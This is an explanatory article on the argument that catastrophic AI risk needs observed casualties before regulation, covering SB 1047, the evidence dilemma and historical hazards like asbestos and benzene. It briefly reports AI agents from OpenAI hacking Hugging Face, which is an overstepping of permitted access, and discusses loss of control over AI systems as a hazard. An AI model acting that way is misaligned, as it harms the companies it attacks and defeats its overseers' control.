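# Demands for observed casualties as proof of catastrophic AI risk

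## What is being demanded, and by whom

A casualty demand is a demand that lawmakers not restrict a hazard until it has visibly killed or injured people. Opponents of rules on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made this demand since at least 2024, usually alongside similar but milder ones. The rules they oppose concern catastrophic risk, the chance that a single event or a series of linked events will cause mass deaths or comparable damage. No AI system is known to have caused such an event. People disagree about what legislators, regulators, judges and company boards should conclude from that.

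Most of these rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so drafters often use the amount of computation used in training instead. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Drafters also set numerical thresholds for catastrophe. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that one California bill set the threshold at 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

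### The dispute over SB 1047

The plainest demand for observed casualties came in response to an earlier California bill. Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, came before the legislature in 2024 and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, described its central duty in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Developers had to test these models for the capability to cause catastrophic harm and, if they found it, take reasonable steps to reduce the danger. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down a model while it remained in their possession.

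The drafters added several duties to that core, none of which depended on anyone having been hurt first. Developers had to write a safety and security protocol and put senior staff in charge of following it, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Inside Global Tech reports that they also had to notify the state's Attorney General of a safety incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* barred them from releasing a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage by certain other routes, such as a cyberattack.

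Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener of 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" in the form of mass casualties or dangerous weapons from advanced models, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. People often quote the first phrase alone, which oversimplifies her position. Much of the letter concerns the state of the science. She argued that standardised tests to confirm whether a system could cause a critical harm did not yet exist, and that the bill tied legal liability to unfinished guidance. She also feared that developers would stop releasing open-source models if they were held responsible for how others used them. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

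On the same day, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) took the other side in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it involved no licensing regime.

Wiener answered Lofgren four days later. He had no casualties to cite. He pointed to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a potential threat from their own models, and to similar concerns at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body. He quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and thought such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" within a year. He added that if legislators waited for standards to become completely clear, they would never legislate. His evidence was real but thinner than his phrase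 "well-documented" suggests. It was largely expert judgement and developers' own warnings, and the letter included no measurement of how much a model helps a would-be attacker.

Later that month, eight organisations, including the trade association NetChoice and the R Street Institute, a think tank, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. In their joint letter (NetChoice 2024), they called the harms it addressed "entirely theoretical". They wrote that there were "no real-world examples" of third parties misusing foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) to cause mass casualty events. By contrast, they considered the damage to California's economy "all too real".

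The Assembly nevertheless passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, as Fortune (2024) reported on 28 August. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, he agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before it acts, and he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. This does not fit the usual account that he sided with the sceptics. He objected that the bill picked out models by their cost and size and ignored where people used them, so a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous and escape the rules. He would not accept a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities.

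Newsom did not define that phrase in the message. It most naturally means a study of what AI systems can do and how quickly that is changing, which researchers can carry out before anyone dies. He did not say how much of it he would need, or what finding would have persuaded him to sign. Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

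### Four different demands

All of these people asked for evidence, and they had different things in mind. Take a single hazard, an AI model that helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Someone who wants evidence before accepting a rule against it might be asking for any of the following:

- *Observed deaths or injuries.* People have fallen ill or died in an outbreak, and investigators have traced it to a model's help.
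- *Any realised harm.* Something bad has already happened through AI, though perhaps nobody was hurt and the harm was of another kind, such as fraud or a break-in at a company.
- *A calibrated probability.* Someone can put a number on the chance of such an outbreak and can show that their numbers deserve trust.
- *A demonstrated capability or mechanism.* Testers have shown that a model can carry a novice through the difficult steps, or analysts have set out the path from model to outbreak in enough detail for others to check it.

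Only the demand for observed deaths or injuries is strictly a demand for casualties, because evidence can satisfy the other three before anyone is killed or hurt.

The eight organisations behind the NetChoice letter come closest to the strict form. They named the event that the bill was meant to prevent and argued against the bill on the grounds that it had never happened. But even they did not promise to support such a law if it did happen. Their main objection was that the bill regulated the development of models instead of punishing misuse, and this objection would apply however many people had died. A legislator who hears that nobody has died can ask whether a death would change the speaker's mind. If it would not, they disagree about who should be liable, and more evidence of harm will not settle that disagreement.

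Applied consistently, the demand for observed casualties becomes a demand for epidemiological proof, which establishes harm by comparing rates of illness or death among people who were exposed to a hazard with those among people who were not. Investigators compare groups because a single death after contact with a product could be a coincidence. This method requires many victims. It also requires time because of latency, the delay between exposure and harm. During that delay, there may be no victims yet, even if there will be many later.

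Lofgren fits better under realised harm. She said that she firmly supported rules against "demonstrable" risks, and her examples included discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes and the displacement of workers, all harms she believed AI was already doing. This is a much lower bar than a death toll. But a regulator can learn almost nothing about pathogens from deepfakes, and a legislature that acts only on harms already visible will end up with good laws only for those harms. The same preference can also appear in legal drafting. In an analysis of a later AI bill, committee staff of the California State Assembly listed an amendment narrowing certain categories of "critical safety incident" to those that actually result in harm. An event that could have hurt someone but did not would then fall outside those categories.

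A demand for calibrated probability concerns the quality of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, over many forecasts, the events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at around 10 per cent, as GZERO Media reported. There is no record of past forecasts of that event against which to check him. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay named after the slang for such estimates, comes nearest to demanding calibrated probability. Its two writers, who describe themselves as long-standing proponents of technological progress, want readers to examine "the assumptions and mathematics" behind claims about catastrophe that only seem precise. They do not make a trustworthy number a condition of any regulation, and they accept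 that AI creates real risks, above all through human misuse, which governments must account for.

The same two writers also ask for a mechanism, the "actual pathways" to catastrophe. So does the columnist at GZERO Media who called the argument for extinction vague. When challenged to be specific, Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, had suggested a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure, and the columnist thought the answer unclear. But the columnist is clearly not waiting for casualties. In the same column, he or she lists AI-aided attempts at bioweapons and a coming wave of cyberattacks among the real dangers, and calls for an international body to govern AI on the model of a central bank.

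Newsom's "trajectory analysis" belongs with demonstrated capability, as do the proposals of some people who favour regulation. While academics argued about what "evidence-based" AI policy should mean, the newsletter Transformer published a reply to those who had taken up the phrase after the veto. Its author conceded that AI systems had yet to help amateurs design bioweapons, but wrote that "ideally we will never have evidence" of such catastrophes in the wild. The author argued for agreeing in advance that if a model shows a given dangerous capability, given protections must follow. Under that scheme, restrictions take effect only after tests have shown the capability. However, evidence of a capability can exist without evidence of a mechanism for harm, and vice versa. A test may show that a model gives expert-level laboratory advice without showing that a novice could act on it, and a detailed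 path from model to outbreak may include a step that no current model can perform.

### The objection in the autumn of 2026

The strict casualty demand is hard to find in the public argument that followed Coxon's resignation in September 2026. The closest thing to it came from the R Street Institute, one of the eight signatories of 2024. In the institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), Marc Hyden compared the new warnings to the supposed Mayan prophecy of 2012 and other failed prophecies of doom, and concluded that AI companies should regulate themselves. The comparison has some force against anyone who asks to be believed merely because they are alarmed. Since the Mayan prophecy wasn't based on test results, the comparison has very little force against warnings that are.

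President Trump dismissed as a "hoax" the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said only that legislators could not rush. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for imposing the story of extinction. The trade group CCIA, which wants federal law to override state AI laws, makes a largely economic case. Its chief economist estimates that the override would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reported. That estimate relies on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity and does not take deaths into account.

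One reason for the shift may be that AI had by then caused some actual harm. During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI (software that carries out tasks without constant human supervision) had hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that the summer's incidents, together with whistleblowers' accounts, should have made the catastrophic risk clear, and asked for binding federal standards. In October, an editorial in The Korea Times, *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), attributed the same incidents to failures of oversight and engineering that ordinary security practice can fix, and noted that experts are far from agreeing on the risk of extinction.

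Disagreement among experts is a weak reason to set a risk aside, because experts can disagree about a risk whether its probability is high or low. The editors did not use it that way, and urged Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and to fund the testing of high-risk models. They disagree with the coalition about how much the government should compel, but neither side proposes to wait for a death. The Hugging Face incident also shows that a demand for realised harm can be met without settling much. People who had asked for an incident now had one, and they argued about whether it resembled the catastrophe that others feared.

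### The evidence dilemma

A problem of timing underlies all four demands. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to the danger. The report is a scientific review by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, and it recommends no particular policy.

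The dilemma is much more serious for some hazards than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's role in cybersecurity, so regulators can work from actual cases in those areas. For risks that may arise from future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. They judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, in which systems would operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. That judgement drew on research from before December 2025, so it does not account for the incidents of the following summer.

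In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that it remains hard to say how far material obstacles, rather than missing knowledge, still hold novices back. The developers took the precaution anyway, without an outbreak to point to or a firm finding that the models were dangerous.

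A demand for casualties settles the dilemma without weighing the two risks. Anyone who adopts it will never restrict a harmless technology because of a false alarm, but accepts that the first evidence may be the event itself. Whether that trade is reasonable depends on how large the first event would be and how much harm a restriction would do, and nobody can work out either from the absence of deaths alone.

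The demand also assigns the burden of proof, usually implicitly. Whoever bears that burden must supply the evidence or lose the argument. When the eight organisations wrote that there were no real-world examples, they placed it on the legislature, which would have to produce an example before passing a law. SB 1047 would have shifted part of the burden to developers by requiring them to test a model before releasing it. The practical case for this shift is that developers hold much of the relevant information and, as Bengio and colleagues note, have incentives to keep it proprietary. Lofgren's letter contains the best reply, which is that developers cannot meet the burden any better than legislators can if no accepted test can yet show whether a model is capable of a critical harm.

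## How victims settled the argument over earlier hazards

In the twentieth century, regulators settled several long disputes about hazardous products with epidemiological proof, the kind of evidence some people now demand for catastrophic AI risk. The proof was sound for asbestos, tobacco, benzene and vinyl chloride, but it usually came long after the first good reason for concern, and researchers could obtain it only because of the way these substances kill.

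### How a count of deaths removes doubt

Benzene, a solvent and chemical raw material, is a small-scale example of the method. Doctors had known since 1897 that it damages bone marrow. By the 1970s they had also reported many cases of leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, in people who worked with it. Reports of single patients could not establish whether benzene was the cause.

Infante, Wagoner and colleagues, in *Leukæmia in Benzene Workers*, made the necessary comparison in 1977 for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research institute for workplace health. They went through these steps:

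1. They defined the exposed group as the 748 white men who had worked directly with benzene between 1940 and 1949 at two sites in Ohio that made a rubber film for wrapping food. They decided which jobs counted as exposed without knowing which workers had died.
2. They allowed for latency by following the men until the middle of 1975. The leukaemia deaths came between 2 and 21 years after first exposure.
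3. They took causes of death from death certificates and found seven deaths from leukaemia.
4. They worked out how many such deaths to expect if benzene did nothing. Death rates among white American men of the same ages, over the same years, gave 1.38. The general population includes people too ill to hold a job, so it is an imperfect match for factory workers. A second comparison group, 1,447 men from an Ohio fibreglass factory, gave 1.48.
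5. They divided the observed deaths by the expected deaths. This gives an estimate of relative risk, the number of times likelier the disease is among exposed people. Here it was about five, and the probability of so large an excess by chance was below 0.002.

The last step is for other researchers to replicate the result, since a single study can contain errors that its authors miss. In the 1990s, American and Chinese government scientists also found raised rates of leukaemia among Chinese workers exposed to benzene. According to *Benzene*, Infante's later history of the case, some of those workers had breathed air with an average of only about 1 part per million (ppm) of benzene.

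An obvious weakness of the 1977 study was that Infante and his colleagues had traced only three-quarters of the men and counted the rest as alive. But this error could only hide deaths, so the true excess was probably larger than they reported. All seven deaths were from two related types of leukaemia, for which they had expected about 0.7 deaths, a tenfold excess.

Consultants to the industry replied that the study had found a cluster of leukaemia that arose by chance, as clusters sometimes do. But the researchers had started with a list of jobs. The objection would have been a good one if they had started with a group of patients and then looked for something the patients had in common.

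### How many people a study needs

Seven deaths were enough because the effect was large, but detecting a smaller effect requires studying far more people. Suppose a disease kills 1 person in 1,000 over a lifetime, and exposure to some product doubles the risk. Let *E* be the expected number of deaths in the exposed group if the product is harmless. Chance makes the actual number vary around *E*, typically by about √*E*.

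A researcher who wants at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm will report an excess only if deaths exceed *E* + 1.645√*E*. If the risk really has doubled, deaths will average 2*E* and vary by about √(2*E*). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this (the study's "power"), the researcher needs the average of 2*E* to lie 0.84 of those variations above the cut-off:

*E* + 1.645√*E* = 2*E* − 0.84√(2*E*)

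Dividing by √*E* gives √*E* = 1.645 + 0.84√2, or about 2.83, so *E* is about 8. At 1 death per 1,000 people, a study would have to follow about 8,000 exposed people for the rest of their lives. The formula slightly underestimates *E* because deaths come in whole numbers, and an exact calculation gives about nine expected deaths. If the product raises the risk by only a tenth, the same formula gives roughly 640,000 people.

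Only 1.38 leukaemia deaths were expected among the workers Infante and his colleagues studied. If benzene had merely doubled the risk of leukaemia, a study of that size would have missed it about 85 per cent of the time. Millions of workers could then have faced twice the normal risk while the best available study found nothing. A negative result therefore means little until the reader knows how large an effect the study could have detected. Infante gives an example from the later dispute over benzene's link to another cancer, multiple myeloma. A critic objected that the risk did not rise with the dose among the Ohio workers, but there had been only four cases, too few to show such a pattern even if one existed.

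### Asbestos and the wait for cancer

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. She wrote that convincing proof would take "reliable comparative statistics of mortality", and that these were "practically unattainable" for any given factory.

Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a history published by the European Environment Agency, recounts how a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease in 1899. The man told Murray that he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room. Murray told a government inquiry about this in 1906, but added that factories were reportedly taking more care over dust, so the disease was less likely to recur. Nobody checked the story of the nine deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

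The first proper count came in 1930. Dr Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, had examined 363 asbestos workers. They found asbestosis, a lung disease, in 66 per cent of those with 20 years or more in the job and in none of those with less than four. The newer workers served as a comparison group, so Merewether and Price did not need an outside one. They probably underestimated the damage, because they examined only people still at work and missed those who had left through illness. Visitors to asbestos plants made a similar mistake for decades. As late as the 1980s, workers would point to the healthy pensioners at the annual party as evidence that the work was safe.

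Parliament's first asbestos dust regulations followed in 1931. But lung cancer from asbestos typically appears 20 to 25 years after first exposure, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that workers at a factory in Rochdale with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company's doctor, who admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil", had previously investigated three times in the district and found no such link.

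In New York, the physician Irving Selikoff noticed that 15 of his 17 patients from one asbestos plant had asbestos diseases. The company refused to give him its records, so he used a trade union's records of insulation workers, who worked with asbestos products but didn't make them. His 1964 study found asbestosis in 339 of 392 men with at least 20 years' exposure, and lung cancer at seven times the normal rate. Gee and Greenberg point out that the excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up. An honest study that stopped at 15 years could therefore have produced a reassuring result.

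Latency also gave manufacturers a defence they could reuse. By the time researchers had measured the risk from one level of dust, factories had usually reduced the dust, and anyone could say that the findings described conditions that no longer existed. A paper presented in 1964 suggested that the hazards at the Rochdale factory might have been "completely eliminated". Nobody could confirm or refute this for another 20 to 40 years. During the 1980s and 1990s, some scientists argued that chrysotile, or white asbestos, was safe, and this debate also delayed the ban, according to *When will we have enough evidence to require improvements at the workplace?*, an editorial of December 2024.

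### Tobacco and the value of repetition

Lung cancer is much more common than leukaemia, and by 1950 most British men smoked. Researchers had to separate the effects of smoking from those of everything else that smokers did or breathed. Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill began with a case-control study. They matched 709 lung cancer patients with 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who did not have the disease, and asked all of them about their smoking. Among the 649 men in each group, 2 of those with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of those without it.

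This design is quick because the disease has already appeared, but it depends on patients' memories and on a good choice of comparison patients. Doll and Hill therefore began a new study in 1951, in which they asked British doctors about their smoking and then waited for deaths. They received about 40,000 usable replies. Over the first ten years, lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smoking men a year and 2.27 per 1,000 of those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, a relative risk of about 32. The risk also rose steadily with the number of cigarettes, which is hard to explain by faulty memory or by some unrelated habit of smokers.

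American researchers reached similar conclusions independently. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1950s study by Wynder and Graham, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52 per cent higher death rate among smokers. The report uses tobacco as a case study in how companies can distort evidence. Governor Newsom had requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047.

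Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. In public they stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that called for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required one line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous", which the companies had lobbied for in place of a stronger warning.

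### Vinyl chloride and the help of a rare disease

Far fewer victims were enough to show that vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, was dangerous. Between September 1967 and December 1973, doctors diagnosed angiosarcoma of the liver in four men from one section of a B.F. Goodrich plant near Louisville, Kentucky. The section employed about 270 people. The United States had only about 25 cases of this cancer a year, according to CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974), the first official report of the outbreak.

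With a US population then of roughly 205 million, a group of 270 people could expect about 0.0002 cases over those six years. More than 270 men had worked in the section because of staff turnover, but even ten times as many would raise the expected number only to 0.002. Four cases were therefore overwhelming evidence that something in the plant was causing cancer. All four men had worked there for at least 14 years, and none had been exposed to the two substances then known to cause the disease.

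It still took two alert doctors, plant physician John Creech and company medical director Maurice Johnson, to notice that men with the same rare tumour, angiosarcoma, had all worked in one department. National statistics would not have revealed the link. Falk and Waxweiler, in *Epidemiological Studies of Vinyl Chloride Health Effects in the United States* (1976), searched death certificates for 1966 to 1973 and found no increase in the cancer. Only two of the certificates they classed as angiosarcoma recorded work in a PVC or plastics plant. Yet by then investigators knew of 17 cases among American workers who made PVC, and had found the disease at five of the eight such plants opened before 1950.

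The same investigators had much less success with lung cancer, a common disease. PVC workers had a raised rate of it, with an unusual pattern of tumour types. But a few lung cancer patients at the plants who had no exposure to vinyl chloride showed a similar pattern, and the investigators could not rule out some other chemical. The liver cases had been easy to interpret because the disease was rare, and legislators can't count on the next hazard causing a rare disease.

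Regulators acted quickly once the human cases were public. On 5 April 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets US workplace limits, imposed an emergency limit of 50 ppm for vinyl chloride (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). The previous limit had been 500 ppm. OSHA's *Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), published on 4 October, set the permanent limit at 1 ppm. A federal appeals court upheld it the following January, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA* (1975).

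Manufacturers had said they could not meet such a limit, and an industry-sponsored study estimated that it would cost more than $25 billion. Within a year, one manufacturer announced a closed production process that almost eliminated workers' exposure, then licensed it to others at a profit. In a note that CDC added in 1997, the physician Philip Landrigan reported that plants had met the limit easily and that new cases among these workers had almost stopped.

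### The delay and its cost

The interval between warning and restriction depends on how each is defined. The first credible warning about benzene could be dated to 1897, when doctors first reported damage to bone marrow, or, by a stricter standard, to the cohort study of 1977. The table uses the first substantial evidence of the harm in question.

| Hazard | First credible warning | Restriction | Interval |
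|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, Deane's report on dust | 1931, UK dust rules; 1999, UK ban | 33 years; 101 years |
| Tobacco | 1950, case-control studies | 1966, US packet warning | 16 years |
| Benzene | 1928, first published leukaemia case | 1987, US limit of 1 ppm | 59 years |
| Vinyl chloride | 1971, tumours in rats | 1974, US limit of 1 ppm | 3 years |

Two of these dates make the regulators look more effective than they were. British authorities brought only two prosecutions under the asbestos rules between 1931 and 1968, and the warning printed on cigarette packets did not restrict anyone.

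The best estimate of the harm caused by delay in banning asbestos comes from the Netherlands and covers only the last part of that delay. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, but the Netherlands did not ban it until 1993. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands, cited by Gee and Greenberg, estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation, and the estimate assumes that people would have obeyed an earlier ban. But the total number of victims came from a Dutch ministry, and a large number is plausible for a disease with a latency of 40 years.

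The benzene estimate is more modest and easier to trace. OSHA first tried to set a limit of 1 ppm in 1977. The American Petroleum Institute challenged it, and the limit did not take effect until 1987, after a Supreme Court ruling required the agency to show a significant risk. Infante and a co-author estimated that the ten-year delay would eventually cause 198 extra deaths from leukaemia and 77 from multiple myeloma. Infante was not neutral, but he used the agency's own risk assessment and left out other blood diseases for lack of data.

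For tobacco, any such figure would require a guess at how many people would have stopped smoking if governments had acted in 1950. For vinyl chloride, the toll of the three-year delay was probably small, but even that is uncertain because men exposed between 1971 and 1974 might not have fallen ill until the 1980s or 1990s.

### The demand for human evidence as a defence

Leaded petrol shows how a reasonable-sounding request for proof can protect a product for half a century. General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead as a petrol additive in the early 1920s. In October 1924, five men died after making it at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The following April, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry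 of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*.

At a US Public Health Service hearing on leaded gasoline on 20 May 1925, Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised the makers, said such a useful product should be judged on facts, not opinions. He said the makers would stop selling it if anyone could show an actual danger to the public. Later writers named this rule after him. It amounts to a promise to act on evidence, and a fair-minded official could easily have accepted it.

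Under the rule, however, the deaths in New Jersey did not count, because those men had handled the concentrated additive and the public would breathe only exhaust. A committee of experts spent several months examining drivers and garage workers. In 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might produce different results. The years of research needed to find out were left largely to industry, and Kehoe's laboratory dominated the field for decades. Howard (2011), in *The Polluters*, a review of a history of industrial pollution, finds such scientists more interesting than the polluters. Many were able and well-meaning, and believed they knew best.

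The Environmental Protection Agency broke with Kehoe's rule in February 1972, when it proposed a limit on lead in petrol. In its view, the Clean Air Act did not require "irrefutable evidence of harm" before the agency took prudent measures. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the official who wrote the proposal still struggled to find scientists willing to support it in public.

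Researchers reported in 1971 that vinyl chloride caused tumours in rats, but most people did not accept that it caused cancer until workers developed it, as Falk and Carter note. There was good reason for caution, because the rats had breathed 30,000 ppm for a year, 60 times the legal limit for workers. The industry had no such excuse for withholding further findings from rats, which it received in confidence and kept from NIOSH for six months, as Environmental Law Reporter records.

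The evidence that benzene causes leukaemia came first from people. At OSHA's hearings in 1977, an opponent of the new exposure limit argued that benzene could not cause leukaemia because nobody had shown that it caused cancer in animals. Animal studies soon showed that it did, and the dispute moved on to how much exposure was dangerous.

### Bradford Hill's reply

In 1965 Hill, Doll's partner in the tobacco studies, told the occupational medicine section of the Royal Society of Medicine how to judge whether an association is causal. He listed nine things to consider: the strength of the association, its consistency across studies, its specificity, whether exposure comes first, whether risk rises with dose, biological plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experimental evidence, and analogy with known causes.

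Hill rejected the use of these nine points as criteria that a hazard must meet, though textbooks often present them that way. He said that none of them can prove or disprove causation, and that none "can be required as a *sine qua non*", a passage quoted in *The need to reform our assessment of evidence from clinical trials*. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* concludes that the points can support a finding that something causes disease, but that a missing point is not grounds for dismissing such a finding. An opponent of a rule who says that a hazard "fails the Bradford Hill criteria" has misread Hill.

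The end of Hill's address bears most directly on the demand for observed casualties. He argued that all scientific work is incomplete and that later knowledge may overturn it, but that this does not entitle anyone to ignore what is already known or postpone the action it seems to call for. He thought the amount of evidence required should depend on the consequences of a wrong decision. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence and replace a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence, but he would want very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, fats or sugar that they enjoyed. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complain that epidemiologists endlessly cite his nine points and overlook this part.

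Hill's argument gives only limited support to early regulation, because he was writing about incomplete evidence and his examples already had an association to interpret. Without any cases, nobody can measure the strength of an association or compare it across studies. Regulators can still consider plausibility, experiment and analogy, but Hill did not say how far these could justify a restriction by themselves.

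### Why researchers could count at all

Counting victims worked for these four hazards because the harm came as many separate cases, spread over decades. Each death added a little information, and most of the exposed people were still alive when researchers drew their conclusions. Researchers could also compare the victims with people who had much less exposure or none. If everyone in Britain had smoked 25 cigarettes a day from the age of fifteen, Doll and Hill could not have compared smokers with non-smokers, however many people died.

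Counting the victims also required society to keep functioning while the deaths accumulated. Selikoff relied on a union's membership records, Doll and Hill on a postal service and a medical register, and Infante and his colleagues on death certificates spanning a quarter of a century. Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos would cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over 35 years, but even with losses that large, hospitals, courts and statistical offices could keep recording the victims and tightening the rules.

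There were also still people to protect when the proof arrived. When Infante and colleagues published their benzene study, which rested on the deaths of seven men, an estimated two million American workers were at risk of exposure.

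## Testing whether casualties could ever settle the matter

Counting victims settled the arguments over asbestos, tobacco, benzene and vinyl chloride because those hazards met certain conditions. A legislator who hears the casualty demand about some other hazard can check whether it meets them too, by asking five questions:

1. *Does the harm come in many separate cases?* A hazard that does nearly all its damage in one event gives researchers nothing to add up.
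2. *Can investigators trace the cases to their cause?* If they can neither recognise individual cases nor compare groups, deaths can mount without telling anyone what to restrict.
3. *Does the hazard stay the same while the cases accumulate?* A death toll describes the product that the victims used, and it is a poor guide to a product that has changed since.
4. *Is the first large event survivable?* Enough of society must come through it to work out what happened and respond.
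5. *Can people stop the exposure afterwards?* Proof protects nobody if the hazard spreads by itself or if its makers cannot recall it.

Waiting for casualties is a slow and unreliable way to learn if cases are few, hard to trace or out of date, though people may still learn something. But however clear the evidence would be, waiting makes no sense if society might not survive the first large event, or if nobody could stop the exposure afterward.

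The table applies the questions to six hazards. Its answers are judgements, and those about AI could change with the technology.

| Hazard | Many separate cases? | Traceable? | Stays the same? | First large event survivable? | Can exposure stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Yes | Yes, by comparing groups | Yes | Yes | Slowly, as old asbestos remains in buildings |
| Reactor accidents | No | The accident, yes; most later cancers, no | Mostly | Yes, so far | Mostly, though contaminated land remains |
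| Deaths linked to chatbots | Yes | Sometimes, from records of conversations | No | Yes | Yes, where a company runs the model |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Yes | The attack, often; AI's part in it, less often | No | Probably | Partly |
| AI-assisted pandemic | No | Poorly | No | Uncertain | No |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Only minor incidents | Minor incidents, yes | No | Possibly not | Possibly not |

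The casualty demand suits chatbots fairly well and cyberattacks in part. It fails for an AI-assisted pandemic and for loss of control.

No AI hazard in the table stays the same for long. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay comparing AI with asbestos and with PFAS, a family of very persistent industrial chemicals, makes a good case that some AI harms will build up unnoticed, as when a hiring system keeps ranking certain candidates a little lower. But the essay concedes that the physics of radiation is stable, while minor changes to an AI model can alter how safe it is. These changes weaken the evidence on both sides. A harmless record for last year's model is weak evidence about this year's, and a developer facing a bad record can reply that the model responsible no longer exists, much as asbestos manufacturers said that their factories had become less dusty.

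Cyberattacks happen as separate incidents, and most are small enough to study. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, describes two that took place before capable AI agents existed. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and in 2021 a ransom attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages across the south-eastern United States. Investigators had time to study both. AI's role in an attack can sometimes be detected too. When attackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed of their changes to the code showed that they were using AI. But after an attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, nobody had confirmed whether AI played a role.

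A pandemic would be much harder to attribute. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with a model's help might carry no sign of it. The company running the model could search its records, but as *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* notes, it may not have kept the conversations, or may prefer to hide them. A competent attacker could also split the work between several accounts, or use a model that no company monitors. The argument about AI could therefore go on as before, even after millions of deaths.

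### Deaths linked to chatbots

AI systems have already played a part in deaths, so the claim that AI has never killed anyone is wrong. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who works on testing AI models, distinguishes deaths involving self-driving cars, industrial accidents and military targeting from those involving language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most of the chatbot deaths that have reached the courts are suicides. These cases come closest to the older pattern, in which people identified victims and legislators then acted.

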